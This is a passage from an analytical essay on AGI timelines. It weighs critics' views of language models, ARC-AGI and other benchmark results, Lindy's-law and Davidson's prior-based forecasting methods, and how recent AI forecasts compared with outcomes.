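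The number of possible programs grows very quickly with program length. With 100 operations, there are ten billion (100⁵) five-step programs. A computer that tests a million programs a second would finish these in under three hours, but would take about three million years to test every ten-step program. Chollet proposes using a neural network to suggest which operations look promising. If it narrows the choice to five at each step, and the right one is always among them, there are only about ten million ten-step programs, which take about ten seconds to test.

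Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), tested how well program search works without a neural network. Their program, AlexNot, solved 13.33% of the public evaluation tasks in ARC-AGI-2 at a cost of $0.000035 each. Combined with the neural system that had won the previous year's contest, it reached 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. Case and Danger don't want the field to return to purely symbolic AI. Their results make a good case for program search as a cheap addition to neural networks, but large language models score far higher on the same kind of puzzle.

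In August 2025 Chollet said he had shortened his estimate of the time until AGI from about ten years to about five, which means around 2030. In October 2026, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) discussed his claim that OpenAI had set back progress to AGI "by five to 10 years". He made that claim in 2024, before he changed his estimate, and was talking about a past delay rather than the time remaining.

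### Marcus: adding rules and symbols

Marcus argues that language models will stay unreliable because they have no explicit rules or facts to check their output against. In a "neurosymbolic" system, a neural network recognises what is in the input and classical software reasons about it.

Marcus, in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* (2026), points to an experiment at Tufts University with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of blocks from one peg to another without putting a larger block on a smaller one. A hybrid system used a neural network to recognise patterns and a symbolic planner to work out the moves. It succeeded 95% of the time with three blocks, against 34% for the best purely neural robot model. With four blocks, which it had not seen in training, it succeeded 78% of the time, while the neural models failed completely. The hybrid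 system also used nearly a hundred times less energy.

Part of that drop occurs because the puzzle takes at least 7 moves with three blocks and 15 with four. If a neural model that solves 34% of the three-block puzzles made independent mistakes at a constant rate per move, it would solve about 10% of the four-block ones. The hybrid's advantage is still large, but Marcus points out that its builders designed it for this task, whereas AGI would have to work out which rules a situation requires.

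In 2020 Marcus published a plan with four parts: hybrid systems, large stores of explicit knowledge, better reasoning, and internal models of the world. In a 2026 post he wrote that the field had made a lot of progress towards hybrid systems but little on the other three parts. He added that it might have reached AGI by now if it had followed the whole plan.

In *six or seven predictions for ai 2026*, Marcus ruled out AGI in 2026 and 2027. His longer forecast has become firmer. In 2025 he told Communications of the ACM that a better idea could come tomorrow or take a decade or more. According to Antithesis' summary of a 2026 talk, *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson*, he said the remaining problems will take at least a decade to solve. These include reasoning about time and space, and forming structured ideas from raw data. That puts AGI in 2036 at the earliest, though one of the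 ideas it needs could still come much sooner.

### The same doubt, different dates

| Forecaster | Event | Date given | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chollet | AGI, as efficient learning of any human skill | around 2030 | August 2025 |
| LeCun | Human-level AI | by about 2034, possibly much later | October 2024 |
| Marcus | Solutions to the problems that still block AGI | 2036 or later | 2026 |
| Sutton | A deep understanding of intelligence | 10% by 2030, 50% by 2040 | July 2026 |

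The four forecast different events, so the table can't be used to rank them by optimism. It does show that people who doubt language models don't necessarily have long timelines. Chollet's date is close to those of many people who expect language models to succeed, while Erdil, who assumes no new paradigm, has a median of 2040 for full automation.

Several of these dates also depend on which research gets funded. Marcus and Chollet both think the enthusiasm for language models slowed the search for alternatives, and Sutton told his interviewer that the industry's focus on human data over the past eight years had disappointed him. If they are right, the success of language models has delayed AGI, and large investments in companies like AMI should bring it forward. Spending on language models may also have helped, by paying for the chips that any alternative will use.

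### Testing the limits of language models

Chollet's own tests have produced the most awkward evidence for his claim about novelty.

| Test | Task | Early results | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Grid puzzles with a few examples | GPT-3: 0% | OpenAI's o3: 87.5% (December 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | Harder grid puzzles | Language models without reasoning: 0% | Gemini 3 Deep Think: 84.6% (February 2026) |
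| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | Unfamiliar games with no instructions | Best models: under 1% | GPT-6 Astra: 62.7% or 99.9% (September 2026) |

The first version of ARC-AGI lasted five years, the second less than one, and the third about six months. In ARC-AGI-3, the player has to explore a game, work out its rules and aim, and then plan. People can solve every game. ARC Prize reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

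Astra's two scores come from different "harnesses", the software that connects a model to the game. The standard harness carried forward only the notes Astra saved, while the other preserved its internal reasoning between requests. With notes alone, Astra scored 38.6% at medium reasoning effort and 62.7% at the maximum. With its reasoning preserved, it scored at least 98% at every setting from medium up. Most of its shortfall under the standard harness therefore came from losing its earlier reasoning. When it kept that reasoning, it could learn an unfamiliar game without any change to its weights.

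This is strong evidence against the view that language models can't adapt to anything new. It is weaker evidence against Sutton, who is concerned with learning over months and years, because a game is short enough for the model to keep most of what matters in its working memory. Chollet's definition of AGI is about how much experience a system needs, but counting actions within a game leaves out any practice the model had in training.

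A high score on one test does not establish AGI either. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that after Astra's release, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared that "AGI has arrived" and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same, but neither defined AGI.

Other tests still show weaknesses where LeCun and Marcus would expect them. In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly and colleagues at Google gave 18 models 544 questions that are easy for people. The five best models got 96–98% right on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants. Mistakes in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with these than with text.

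LeCun can fairly point to the perception errors, and Marcus to the inconsistency. But the researchers built the exam from questions that some model had got wrong, so it exaggerates how often models fail in ordinary use. Occasional random errors could also explain the drop to 86% without any deep gap in understanding, because a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, would get five tries in a row right about 86% of the time. Such errors would still matter a great deal in a job with hundreds of steps.

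The humanoid robot test bears more directly on LeCun's argument that text teaches little about the physical world. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. If the episodes were independent, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 51% to 70%. A model with no grasp of space or movement could hardly have done this. But a system that fails 39 times in 100 is far from ready for physical work, and real robots also have to cope with friction and worn parts.

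These results all concern the limits of language models, so they neither support nor undermine the proposed alternatives, which need successes of their own. Marcus has tried to test the broader claim with ten challenges that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage set at the end of 2024. In September 2026, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that AI had solved "approximately zero" of them. One challenge is to turn arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check. AI has since done this for many research-level proofs, so zero now looks too low, though being able to do it for arbitrary proofs is a harder standard.

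### Are today's systems already hybrids?

Marcus could reply that the systems passing these tests are no longer pure language models. He makes this argument about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* (April 2026). Its leaked source code contained a 3,167-line component built around if-then rules, with 486 branch points. Marcus calls this classical symbolic AI and says Claude Code works so well because of it rather than because of scaling. His other examples are AlphaProof, which pairs a neural network with a proof checker, and chatbots that run the code they write.

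NVIDIA (2026) provides some support for Marcus's argument. In August, NVIDIA's engineers raised Claude Opus 5's score on ARC-AGI-3 from 30% to 100% by putting it inside an agent system called AVO. The model stayed the same, so the surrounding software must account for the gain. But two weeks later Astra reached nearly the same score with a harness that did little more than preserve its reasoning, which suggests that a better model can replace much of that software. The if-then rules in Claude Code also can't write a program by themselves. To show that the rules matter more than scaling, Marcus would need to compare a weak model and a strong one in the same harness, and he gives no such comparison.

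His definition may also be too broad. A commenter on the essay noted that OpenAI was already filtering GPT-3's output with simple string matching. If that makes a system neurosymbolic, nearly every commercial chatbot has been neurosymbolic from the start, and the claim that AGI needs a hybrid excludes almost nothing.

The boundary is unclear for the other proposals too. ARC Prize observed Astra describing games as logical rules and inventing its own shorthand to keep track of them. These descriptions resemble the compact programs Chollet wants machines to find, except that a language model wrote them. In 2024, Chollet described o3 as searching over programs written in ordinary language. Reinforcement learning on language models is also a limited form of learning from experience. Sutton welcomes agents as a chance for the industry to return to such learning, but today's models still do most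 of it before release, on problems their developers chose. LeCun's proposal is the easiest to keep separate, since a system that predicts in an abstract space has a different training objective from one that predicts words.

The four also disagree about what should change. Sutton objects to building human knowledge into AI because he thinks it holds back progress in the long run, while Marcus wants more explicit knowledge built in. If hand-written rules turn out to be essential, that would strengthen Marcus's case and weaken Sutton's, even though both would have been right that language models alone weren't enough.

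The value of *p* depends heavily on what counts as the present approach, as does the answer to the AAAI panel's question. *p* may be close to zero for a network that only predicts text and still high for the systems AI companies now build around such a network. Marcus's argument about Claude Code commits him to the narrow meaning. Under that meaning, Anthropic or OpenAI could build AGI within a few years without contradicting his view of language models. It would contradict only his estimate that the remaining problems will take at least a decade to solve.

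## How long a missing breakthrough would take

LeCun, Sutton, Chollet and Marcus each have a replacement for language models in mind. A forecaster who shares their doubts but has no favourite replacement needs another way to estimate when the missing idea will come. They could look at how long ago the last big idea arrived, count the years in which researchers have tried and failed to build AGI, or ask how soon AI could search for the missing idea. The answers range from a year or two to several centuries, partly because the methods are used to estimate the dates of different events.

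### Lindy's law

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a May 2026 essay for Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argued that AGI could come soon even if it needs a new paradigm. He relied on Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that whatever has gone on for some time will probably go on for about as long again. Here, it is the wait since the last big advance that has gone on. If that advance came *s* years ago, then

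P(no advance of that size in the next *t* years) = *s* / (*s* + *t*)

This probability falls to one half when *t* equals *s*, so the median wait is *s*. It is three quarters when *t* is *s*/3, so there is a 25% chance that the wait will be shorter than *s*/3. The transformer was nine years old in 2026, which gives a median wait of nine years for another advance of the same size and a lower quartile of three years.

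Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, derives the rule from ignorance about how often something happens. Suppose the chance of an advance is the same every year, but nobody knows what it is, and every value up to some maximum *K* seems equally likely. Averaged over those values, the chance of going *T* years without an advance is roughly 1/(*KT*) when *T* is large. After *s* years without one, the chance of going another *t* years is

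[1 / *K*(*s* + *t*)] ÷ [1 / *Ks*] = *s* / (*s* + *t*)

The underlying chance never changes, but each uneventful year is evidence that it is low.

The astrophysicist Richard Gott reached the same rule by assuming that the present is a random moment in the whole period. The present then has a 50% chance of falling in the middle half of the period, which would make the time remaining between one third and three times the time elapsed. Gott tried this at the Berlin Wall in 1969, when the wall was eight years old, and predicted that it would last between 2.66 and 24 more years. It fell 20 years later.

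Alexander's essay lists the landmarks that led to today's language models. The rule gives a very different wait for each:

| Last advance of comparable size | Years ago | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning before answering (2024) | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
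| Multi-layer networks (1967) | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |
| First neural networks (1950s) | about 70 | 23 years | 70 years | 210 years |

Alexander chose the transformer and deep learning by asking how far back AGI and language models would share an ancestor. He argues that AGI will very likely use neural networks, because the brain is one, and that critics such as LeCun and Marcus usually say the field went wrong at language models. That is a fair reading of them. Someone who thinks AGI needs an idea as basic as the neural network would use the last row, and the rule can't show that they are wrong. The forecaster has to first judge how big the missing idea is, and that judgement largely determines the date.

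The rule also uses only the most recent gap. Alexander's list has four advances at least as big as the transformer in about 70 years, an average of one every 17.5 years. If they arrive at random at that rate, the next has a 50% chance of arriving within about 12 years and a 25% chance of arriving within about five. This would put it somewhat later than Alexander estimates, but not late enough to change his conclusion.

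A bigger problem is that the next advance of that size may not be the one needed for AGI. If, to use an invented figure, only one in three such advances were the right kind, those would come every 52 years on average, and the median wait would be 36 years. Alexander gives a 25% chance of an advance of a certain size within three to five years. That is a forecast of AGI only if the first such advance is enough.

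Lindy's law also assumes that the forecaster knows nothing else. Ord points out that any further information changes the answer. For example, we know roughly how long people live, so nobody should expect an 80-year-old to live another 80 years. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Alexander uses the law to give the trend of rapid AI progress, then seven years old, a 22% chance of ending within two years. He recommends the law for "conditions of true ignorance" and says that understanding the process is better.

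### Treating each year as a trial

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Tom Davidson (2021) tries to combine ignorance about AI with some knowledge of how long ambitious projects take. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began as a field. Each year this person learns how much effort has gone into AI and that AGI has not arrived. Davidson asks what probability they should give to AGI arriving by the end of 2036. He defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

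The simplest estimate uses a rule from the 18th-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace for repeated trials with an unknown chance of success. After *n* failures, the rule gives the next trial a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of succeeding. If each year of research is a trial, there had been 64 failures by the end of 2020, so the rule gave AGI a 1/66 chance of arriving in 2021 and a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2036. But the same rule would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research and a 91% chance in the first ten, and hardly any ambitious project succeeds that fast.

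Davidson therefore lets the forecaster choose the chance for the first year. If it is 1/*N*, then after *n* failures, in the standard version of the model,

chance of AGI in the next year = 1 / (*N* + *n*)

Davidson's central choice was 1/300, so the chance for 2021 was 1/(300 + 64), or 1/364. The chance of failing in all 16 years is a product in which nearly everything cancels:

363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379

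That leaves a 4.2% chance of AGI by 2036.

The result has the same form as Lindy's law, with *s* = 363 and *t* = 16. Davidson's model behaves as if researchers had already failed for 363 years. Of these, 64 are real and the other 299 represent the expectation that AGI is hard. The median further wait in this version is also 363 years. Alexander's rule gives a very different answer mainly because it estimates the timing of an event that has happened several times, whereas nobody has ever built AGI.

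The first-year chance affects the model's forecast more than any other input, and Davidson had only weak evidence for it. Eleven successful scientific and technological projects took a median of 75 years, but a list of successes leaves out the fields that failed. A notable mathematical conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved each year, although building AGI may have little in common with proving a theorem. Davidson settled on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, which gives a 1.5% to 9% chance of AGI by 2036.

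A year of work by a few dozen people in the 1950s also seems less likely to produce AGI than a year of work by today's industry. Davidson therefore also defined a trial as a 1% increase in all the AI research ever done, and alternatively as a 1% increase in the computing power used to develop the largest system.

| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
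| 1% more total research | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% more computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% |

These are chances of AGI by 2036. The last two rows are higher because research effort and computing power were growing fast, so each year contained more trials. Davidson combined all three, allowed an initial 10% chance that AGI is impossible, and arrived at 8% by 2036, with plausible values from 1% to 18%. The central estimate for 2100 was 20%. If AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025, the 2036 estimate would fall to 4.6%.

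One commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a guide to Davidson's model, called the model "useless" because AGI research has no clear first trial, let alone one with a sensible probability. Years of research are indeed not separate attempts. Davidson defends the model by arguing that the trials are only a way to produce a probability distribution over the total effort AGI might take, and that one can judge whether this distribution is reasonable without believing that research consists of trials.

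AGI may also need several breakthroughs. Davidson tested versions in which researchers must achieve two or a hundred independent goals, keeping the chance of success within the first century the same. The central 4.2% rose to 5.4% with two goals and 6.9% with a hundred, because early success became less likely and later success more likely. Davidson assumed nothing about how many of the goals remain, so there could be just one left. Marcus, who thinks the field has made little progress on three of the four parts of his plan, would have to give a lower figure.

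The model deliberately leaves out what AI can do, so 4.6% is a poor forecast for anyone who thinks today's systems are on the way to AGI. Davidson's later models, which use that evidence, give much earlier dates. The figure is more relevant to someone who thinks language models won't lead to AGI and that their progress is no evidence of when it will arrive. Even this person can't get a tiny probability from the decades of failure alone, because 64 years without AGI lowered the model's yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/364. To go much below 5% by 2036, they must have expected from the start that AGI would take centuries.

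Davidson thinks Lindy's law usually predicts waits that are too short. For example, a building that has stood for a month will probably stand for much longer than another month, because buildings generally do. Alexander thinks the law's predictions are too long in this case. He calls his own figures a "useful upper bound" because the number of AI researchers is growing at an unprecedented rate and AI will soon add to it.

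Their disagreement depends partly on whether ideas get harder to find. If one counts research effort since 2017 instead of years, and effort grows by 11% a year (the rate Davidson took from the growth in published papers), the total would double in about four and a half more years. The median wait for another breakthrough like the transformer would then be half of Alexander's nine years. This assumes that an hour of research is as productive in 2030 as in 2017. Davidson instead assumes that each 1% increase in total effort is equally likely to produce the breakthrough. Under that assumption, steady growth in the number of researchers only keeps the yearly chance of success constant, and nine years becomes an upper bound only if growth speeds up.

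Alexander has a good case that it will. Davidson's warning still applies to the particular idea AGI needs, since nobody has found it yet and the intervals between earlier advances may be of little help in predicting when someone will.

### Letting AI look for the idea

Both calculations assume that the search for ideas will go as it has in the past. Dwarkesh Patel now expects it to go much faster. For about a year and a half, he had been one of the main people arguing that AI was held back in real jobs by its inability to learn as people do. An undated episode of the Limitless Podcast gives his chance of AGI by 2040 as 60%. Earlier in 2026, he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away.

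In his essay of 13 November, Patel wrote that he expects AI as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, but that it might be only a couple of months away. He expects AI as good as the best experts in every field by 2030, but thinks it could come as early as 2027. He still doubts that today's models can learn on the job, and says that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't be his video editor. In the formula for averaging over paradigms, he has mainly raised the chance of early AGI if the present approach is not enough, because he expects automated researchers to find whatever it lacks.

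Patel argues that mathematicians and AI companies want different things. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, so inventing group theory matters more to them than settling a long list of conjectures. An AI company mostly wants methods that train better models, and it can use them without knowing why they work. He also argues that deep learning has needed little new theory in the past 15 years. If so, a system that keeps trying ideas and connects results from neighbouring fields would be even more useful in AI research than it has been in mathematics.

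*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) provides some support for this. It attributes most of the gains in algorithmic efficiency to many small changes that add up, rather than to a few breakthroughs like the transformer. But algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute a model needs to reach a level of performance that some model has already reached, so many small efficiency gains might never add up to an ability that no model has.

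The transformer is a harder test. Patel reports that Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, argues it could have been invented two years earlier. Many researchers already knew about attention, its central mechanism, which lets a model draw on any part of a long text. An AI that had read every paper might have put the pieces together sooner. This is plausible, though inventions tend to look easier in hindsight. It also suggests a modest gain, shortening the gap between modern deep learning and the transformer from seven years to five. Patel's argument depends on automated researchers doing far better, by working in huge numbers or by finding ideas whose pieces don't yet exist.

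Patel answered several objections from readers later that month. One reader, who uses AI at work every day, saw nothing like the progress Patel described. Patel agreed that AI is worse than people at almost everything, but replied that it only needs to be good at AI research, because the results would then improve it at everything else. He pointed to the transformer, which spread beyond translation, and to reasoning models, which developers first got working on school mathematics and simple programming problems and later proved useful in many other fields.

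Patel doesn't expect a shortage of training data to hold automated researchers back much. Davidson argued more cautiously in a September 2026 article for Forethought that data bottlenecks will slow an intelligence explosion but not prevent it. The supply of chips for experiments, which Erdil emphasises, could also slow the search.

Toby Ord's objection, in an essay that Patel quotes, is that there is "very little evidence" that AI can ask powerful questions or open up profound new fields, though he doesn't claim that it never will. He divides research into layers, placing the choice of which questions to ask above proving a stated theorem, and the invention of concepts that make new questions possible above both. Before Claude Shannon created information theory, for example, nobody could even state a theorem about how much information a noisy channel can carry. Ord also puts in this top layer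 connectionism (the idea of building intelligence from networks of simple units) and the idea that intelligence is a form of compression.

Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without any of those abilities. That shows how far a system can get on a problem someone else has stated precisely. Continual learning can be stated partly in this way, because researchers can give a system an unfamiliar job and check whether it has improved after six months. Finding the method could still require a concept nobody has thought of, and a six-month test gives slow feedback to a system that learns from thousands of attempts.

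The history of neural networks poses a problem for Patel's view. Researchers had the idea in the 1950s, but it did not become the basis of modern deep learning until about 2010, mostly because computers were too small. An automated researcher that kept only the ideas with the best test scores would probably have dropped neural networks in 1970. A June 2026 interview with the mathematics educator Grant Sanderson on Patel's own Dwarkesh Podcast covered a similar problem in mathematics, where confirming the value of a conceptual breakthrough can take a century.

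Today's computers are large enough to test most ideas properly, so the next good one is less likely to go untested for decades. Patel has shown that AI could search much faster among ideas that an affordable experiment can prove. It is not known whether the missing idea is one of these. METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic doesn't settle the question, because it was for well-specified tasks. Better evidence would be a new architecture that an AI proposed without being told what to look for, and that people adopted because it does something older models can't.

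### From the idea to a working system

Turning a published idea into AGI would take time. ChatGPT came out five years after the transformer. Alexander thinks most of that time went into scaling up, and that the next paradigm could skip this stage because the companies already have the computers.

The delay has been shortest when a new idea could reuse what developers already had. Developers could add reasoning before answering to existing language models, so it spread within months of appearing in 2024. A design like LeCun's could use the same chips but not the same trained models, and its developers would have to work out how to train it at large scale. That would probably take longer than adding reasoning did, but less time than the transformer took.

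If the first advance of a given size is enough for AGI, one can add a delay to Alexander's waits:

| Size of the advance | Chance | AGI by, with a one-year delay | AGI by, with a five-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 25% | 2030 | 2034 |
| Transformer | 50% | 2036 | 2040 |
| Deep learning | 25% | 2032 | 2036 |
| Deep learning | 50% | 2043 | 2047 |

The longer delay raises the 25th-percentile wait for an advance like the transformer from about four years to eight, but changes the medians much less. The delay therefore matters most to Alexander's main claim, that people who expect a new paradigm should still take AGI in the next few years seriously. That claim still holds if the delay is a year or two, but a five-year delay would move most of the early probability into the 2030s.

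Companies may also be slow to adopt a new idea while the old one is still profitable. *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, a March 2026 blog post, cites a survey that found the ten best models on every major benchmark were all transformers. Developers had changed the transformer substantially, for instance by having each word activate only part of the network, but they had not replaced it. The survey can't show whether rival designs were worse or just had less funding.

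Continual learning also has a commercial problem, as a reader of Astral Codex Ten pointed out. A company that releases a new model every few months has little reason to let the old one keep learning. Each customer would need a separate copy, and what it had learned would be lost at the next upgrade. The reader expected companies to become more interested if their current approach to scaling stopped working. Another thought companies were already trying every approach they could because they are racing each other to AGI.

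Alexander agrees that the leading companies won't risk a new paradigm while scaling works. If scaling stopped working, he expects a few months of confusion while they try existing proposals, and then progress to resume where it stopped. He concludes that extrapolating from language models gives the best forecast, even if language models never become AGI. Genewein and colleagues think the current paradigm could reach its limits by the end of the decade but might equally well keep going. If Alexander is right, reaching those limits in 2030 would hardly change when AGI arrives.

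His own example of aircraft speed records suggests otherwise. In Astral Codex Ten he describes how jets replaced propellers and other engines followed, each taking over when the previous one reached its limit. The last of them reached about 3,500 kilometres an hour, and the record still stands because nobody has had enough reason to pay for something faster. AI companies have far more reason to pay, so they are unlikely to stop for lack of money. But money can't guarantee a usable idea when they need one, and a few months would be enough only if someone had already found it.

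## How recent forecasts of AI progress turned out

Forecasts of AI test scores, company revenue and mathematical results for 2025 and 2026 can already be compared with what happened, unlike a forecast that AGI will arrive in 2040. Most forecasts of what AI would be able to do predicted slower progress than occurred, while company leaders often promised results by dates that proved too early.

### The record before 2012

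Early AI forecasts have a poor reputation. In the late 1950s Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years (Open Philanthropy, 2016), but it took about forty.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, collected 95 predictions, made since 1950, of when human-level AI would arrive. Most commonly, people predicted it would arrive 15 to 25 years later, and the 15 predictions that had already failed followed much the same pattern. They hadn't expected experts to do well, because people develop good judgement by quickly finding out whether they were right, and nobody forecasting human-level AI has had that feedback.

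Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, came from a spreadsheet mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the data did not record whether each predictor was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had used a column recording whether a prediction relied on expert authority, so Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec each appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016) accepted the correction in a post with the same title. When Armstrong sorted the predictions by people's actual backgrounds, 54% of AGI researchers' predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% of other AI researchers' predictions. MIRI, the research institute where Sotala worked, said the sample was also skewed because people who thought AI was close were probably more likely to publish a date.

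The study's distinction between "grind" and "insight" has held up better. Armstrong and Sotala thought people could predict progress that comes from steady work and money, but not progress that needs a new idea, such as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

### Forecasts and outcomes

Two reviews cover most of the recent forecasts. Epoch AI scored the answers 421 people gave to a survey about 2025 run by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress. In October 2026, Todd, who sits on the LEAP panel, scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own.

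The table includes four benchmarks: FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems with checkable answers), SWE-bench Verified (bugs in real Python projects), Cybench (professional cybersecurity challenges), and LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming problems).

| Subject | Forecaster | Made | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | AI Digest median | Winter 2024–25 | 40% | 40.7% |
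| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | AI Digest median | Winter 2024–25 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, end of 2025 | AI Digest median | Winter 2024–25 | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | AI Digest median | Winter 2024–25 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd | 2025 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| FrontierMath, by 2030 | LEAP experts' median | 2025 | 75% | 94% by September 2026 |
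| LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | Todd | 2025 | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | LEAP experts' median | April–May 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Largest AI company's annualised revenue, September 2026 | *AI 2027* | April 2025 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| Overall pace of progress | *AI 2027* | April 2025 | 100% | 70–90% |
| AI solves a problem like the Millennium Prize ones | AI researchers' median | December 2024 | About 2054 | September 2026 |
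| AI solves or substantially helps solve a Millennium Prize problem | LEAP experts' median | 2025 | 60% chance by 2040 | September 2026 |
| AI writes 90% of code | Dario Amodei | March 2025 | Within 3–6 months | Missed |
| Large effects on jobs and output | Most forecasters | 2025 | None by 2026 | None by October 2026 |

The forecast in the first row looks almost perfect, but some respondents answered after OpenAI announced its o3 model, which happened while the survey was open. The model scored 24% on FrontierMath, up from a previous best of 2%. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, that score already beat the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before the announcement. Those who answered later gave much higher forecasts.

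Todd's 32% was more optimistic than most, yet AI passed it about a year early. He gives two reasons for this kind of error. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress that had begun in 2024 would last, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how scores rise. Steady progress tends to multiply a low score, so a model that has gone from 2% to 4% is more likely to go later from 10% to 20% than from 10% to 12%.

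The LEAP experts seem to have made the first mistake too. METR's best 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours when their survey opened on 20 April 2026. Their forecast of 3.4 hours for December implies a doubling about every seven months, the trend until mid-2024. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when the horizon would reach eight hours, and the experts' median answer was 2030. That is about 1.2 doublings from 3.4 hours, so the experts expected growth to slow to perhaps one doubling every two or three years. At one doubling every four months, the horizon would reach eight hours before the end of 2026.

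*AI 2027* made the opposite error on most measures, predicting faster progress than occurred. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, in which the scenario's authors graded themselves, put progress at 70–90% of the scenario's speed. At 80%, a development the scenario placed two years after publication would take two and a half years. The 70–90% range depends on the method of averaging. In their February review, Lifland and Kokotajlo got 58–66% by averaging over categories of prediction, but a mean of 75% and a median of 84% over individual predictions. They arrived at two figures for growth in the time horizon, 104% and 66% of the predicted pace, because the graph published with the scenario contained an error and didn't match the model behind it.

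Revenue is the main measure of AI progress that grew faster than even *AI 2027* forecast. Many of the AI Digest respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple in 2025, but it grew almost fivefold. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two had reached $100 billion by July. Assessments of forecasts can go out of date just as fast. In June a scorecard of Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 forecasts, *Situational Awareness* (2026), put AI revenue well behind the $100 billion he had sketched. If the two companies' revenue can be counted together, it reached that figure about a month later.

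### Mathematics

The largest errors were in mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI published its AI agents' computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. AI researchers' median forecast for a result of that kind, made less than two years earlier, was about 28 years too late. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with AI, followed in November.

The LEAP experts' forecast of 60% by 2040 isn't wrong in the same way, since the event happened before 2040. Their shorter-range forecasts, 10% by 2027 and 20% by 2030, are more informative. Todd gave 7% by December 2027. Events with a 7% chance sometimes happen, so one result can't prove that Todd's estimate was unreasonable, but it favours a forecast of 50% over Todd's by about seven to one.

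Few people had predicted this. Todd names Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who did so in July 2025. Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy". Todd had expected a wider gap between solving hard problems with known answers, as in FrontierMath, and having new ideas. By October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems, so Navier–Stokes is hard to dismiss as a lucky exception. These successes aren't independent, though, because many came from the same few models.

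### Forecasts that were too early

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said AI would write 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026) found that AI had not reached 90% by September 2025. Anthropic relies heavily on AI coding, but by July 2026, sixteen months after the forecast, Claude was writing only 80% of the company's code, according to an Anthropic figure reported in Wiblin's *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026).

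AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) also marks two predictions about 2025 as missed. Sam Altman predicted that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Elon Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of it. Musk was far off, but Altman was close, at least in programming. Wiblin describes how tens of thousands of programmers began trusting agents with whole projects in December 2025, after the release of Claude Opus 4.5.

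Only one of the ledger's five settled forecasts came true, but the ledger covers the most prominent predictions, which are probably less accurate than average. Its grades also depend on how each prediction is interpreted. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years and that people should stop training them. The ledger's test of this was the number of radiologists in the United States, which rose 17% between 2014 and 2023. The increase shows that Hinton's career advice was wrong, but it doesn't measure how well the software read scans.

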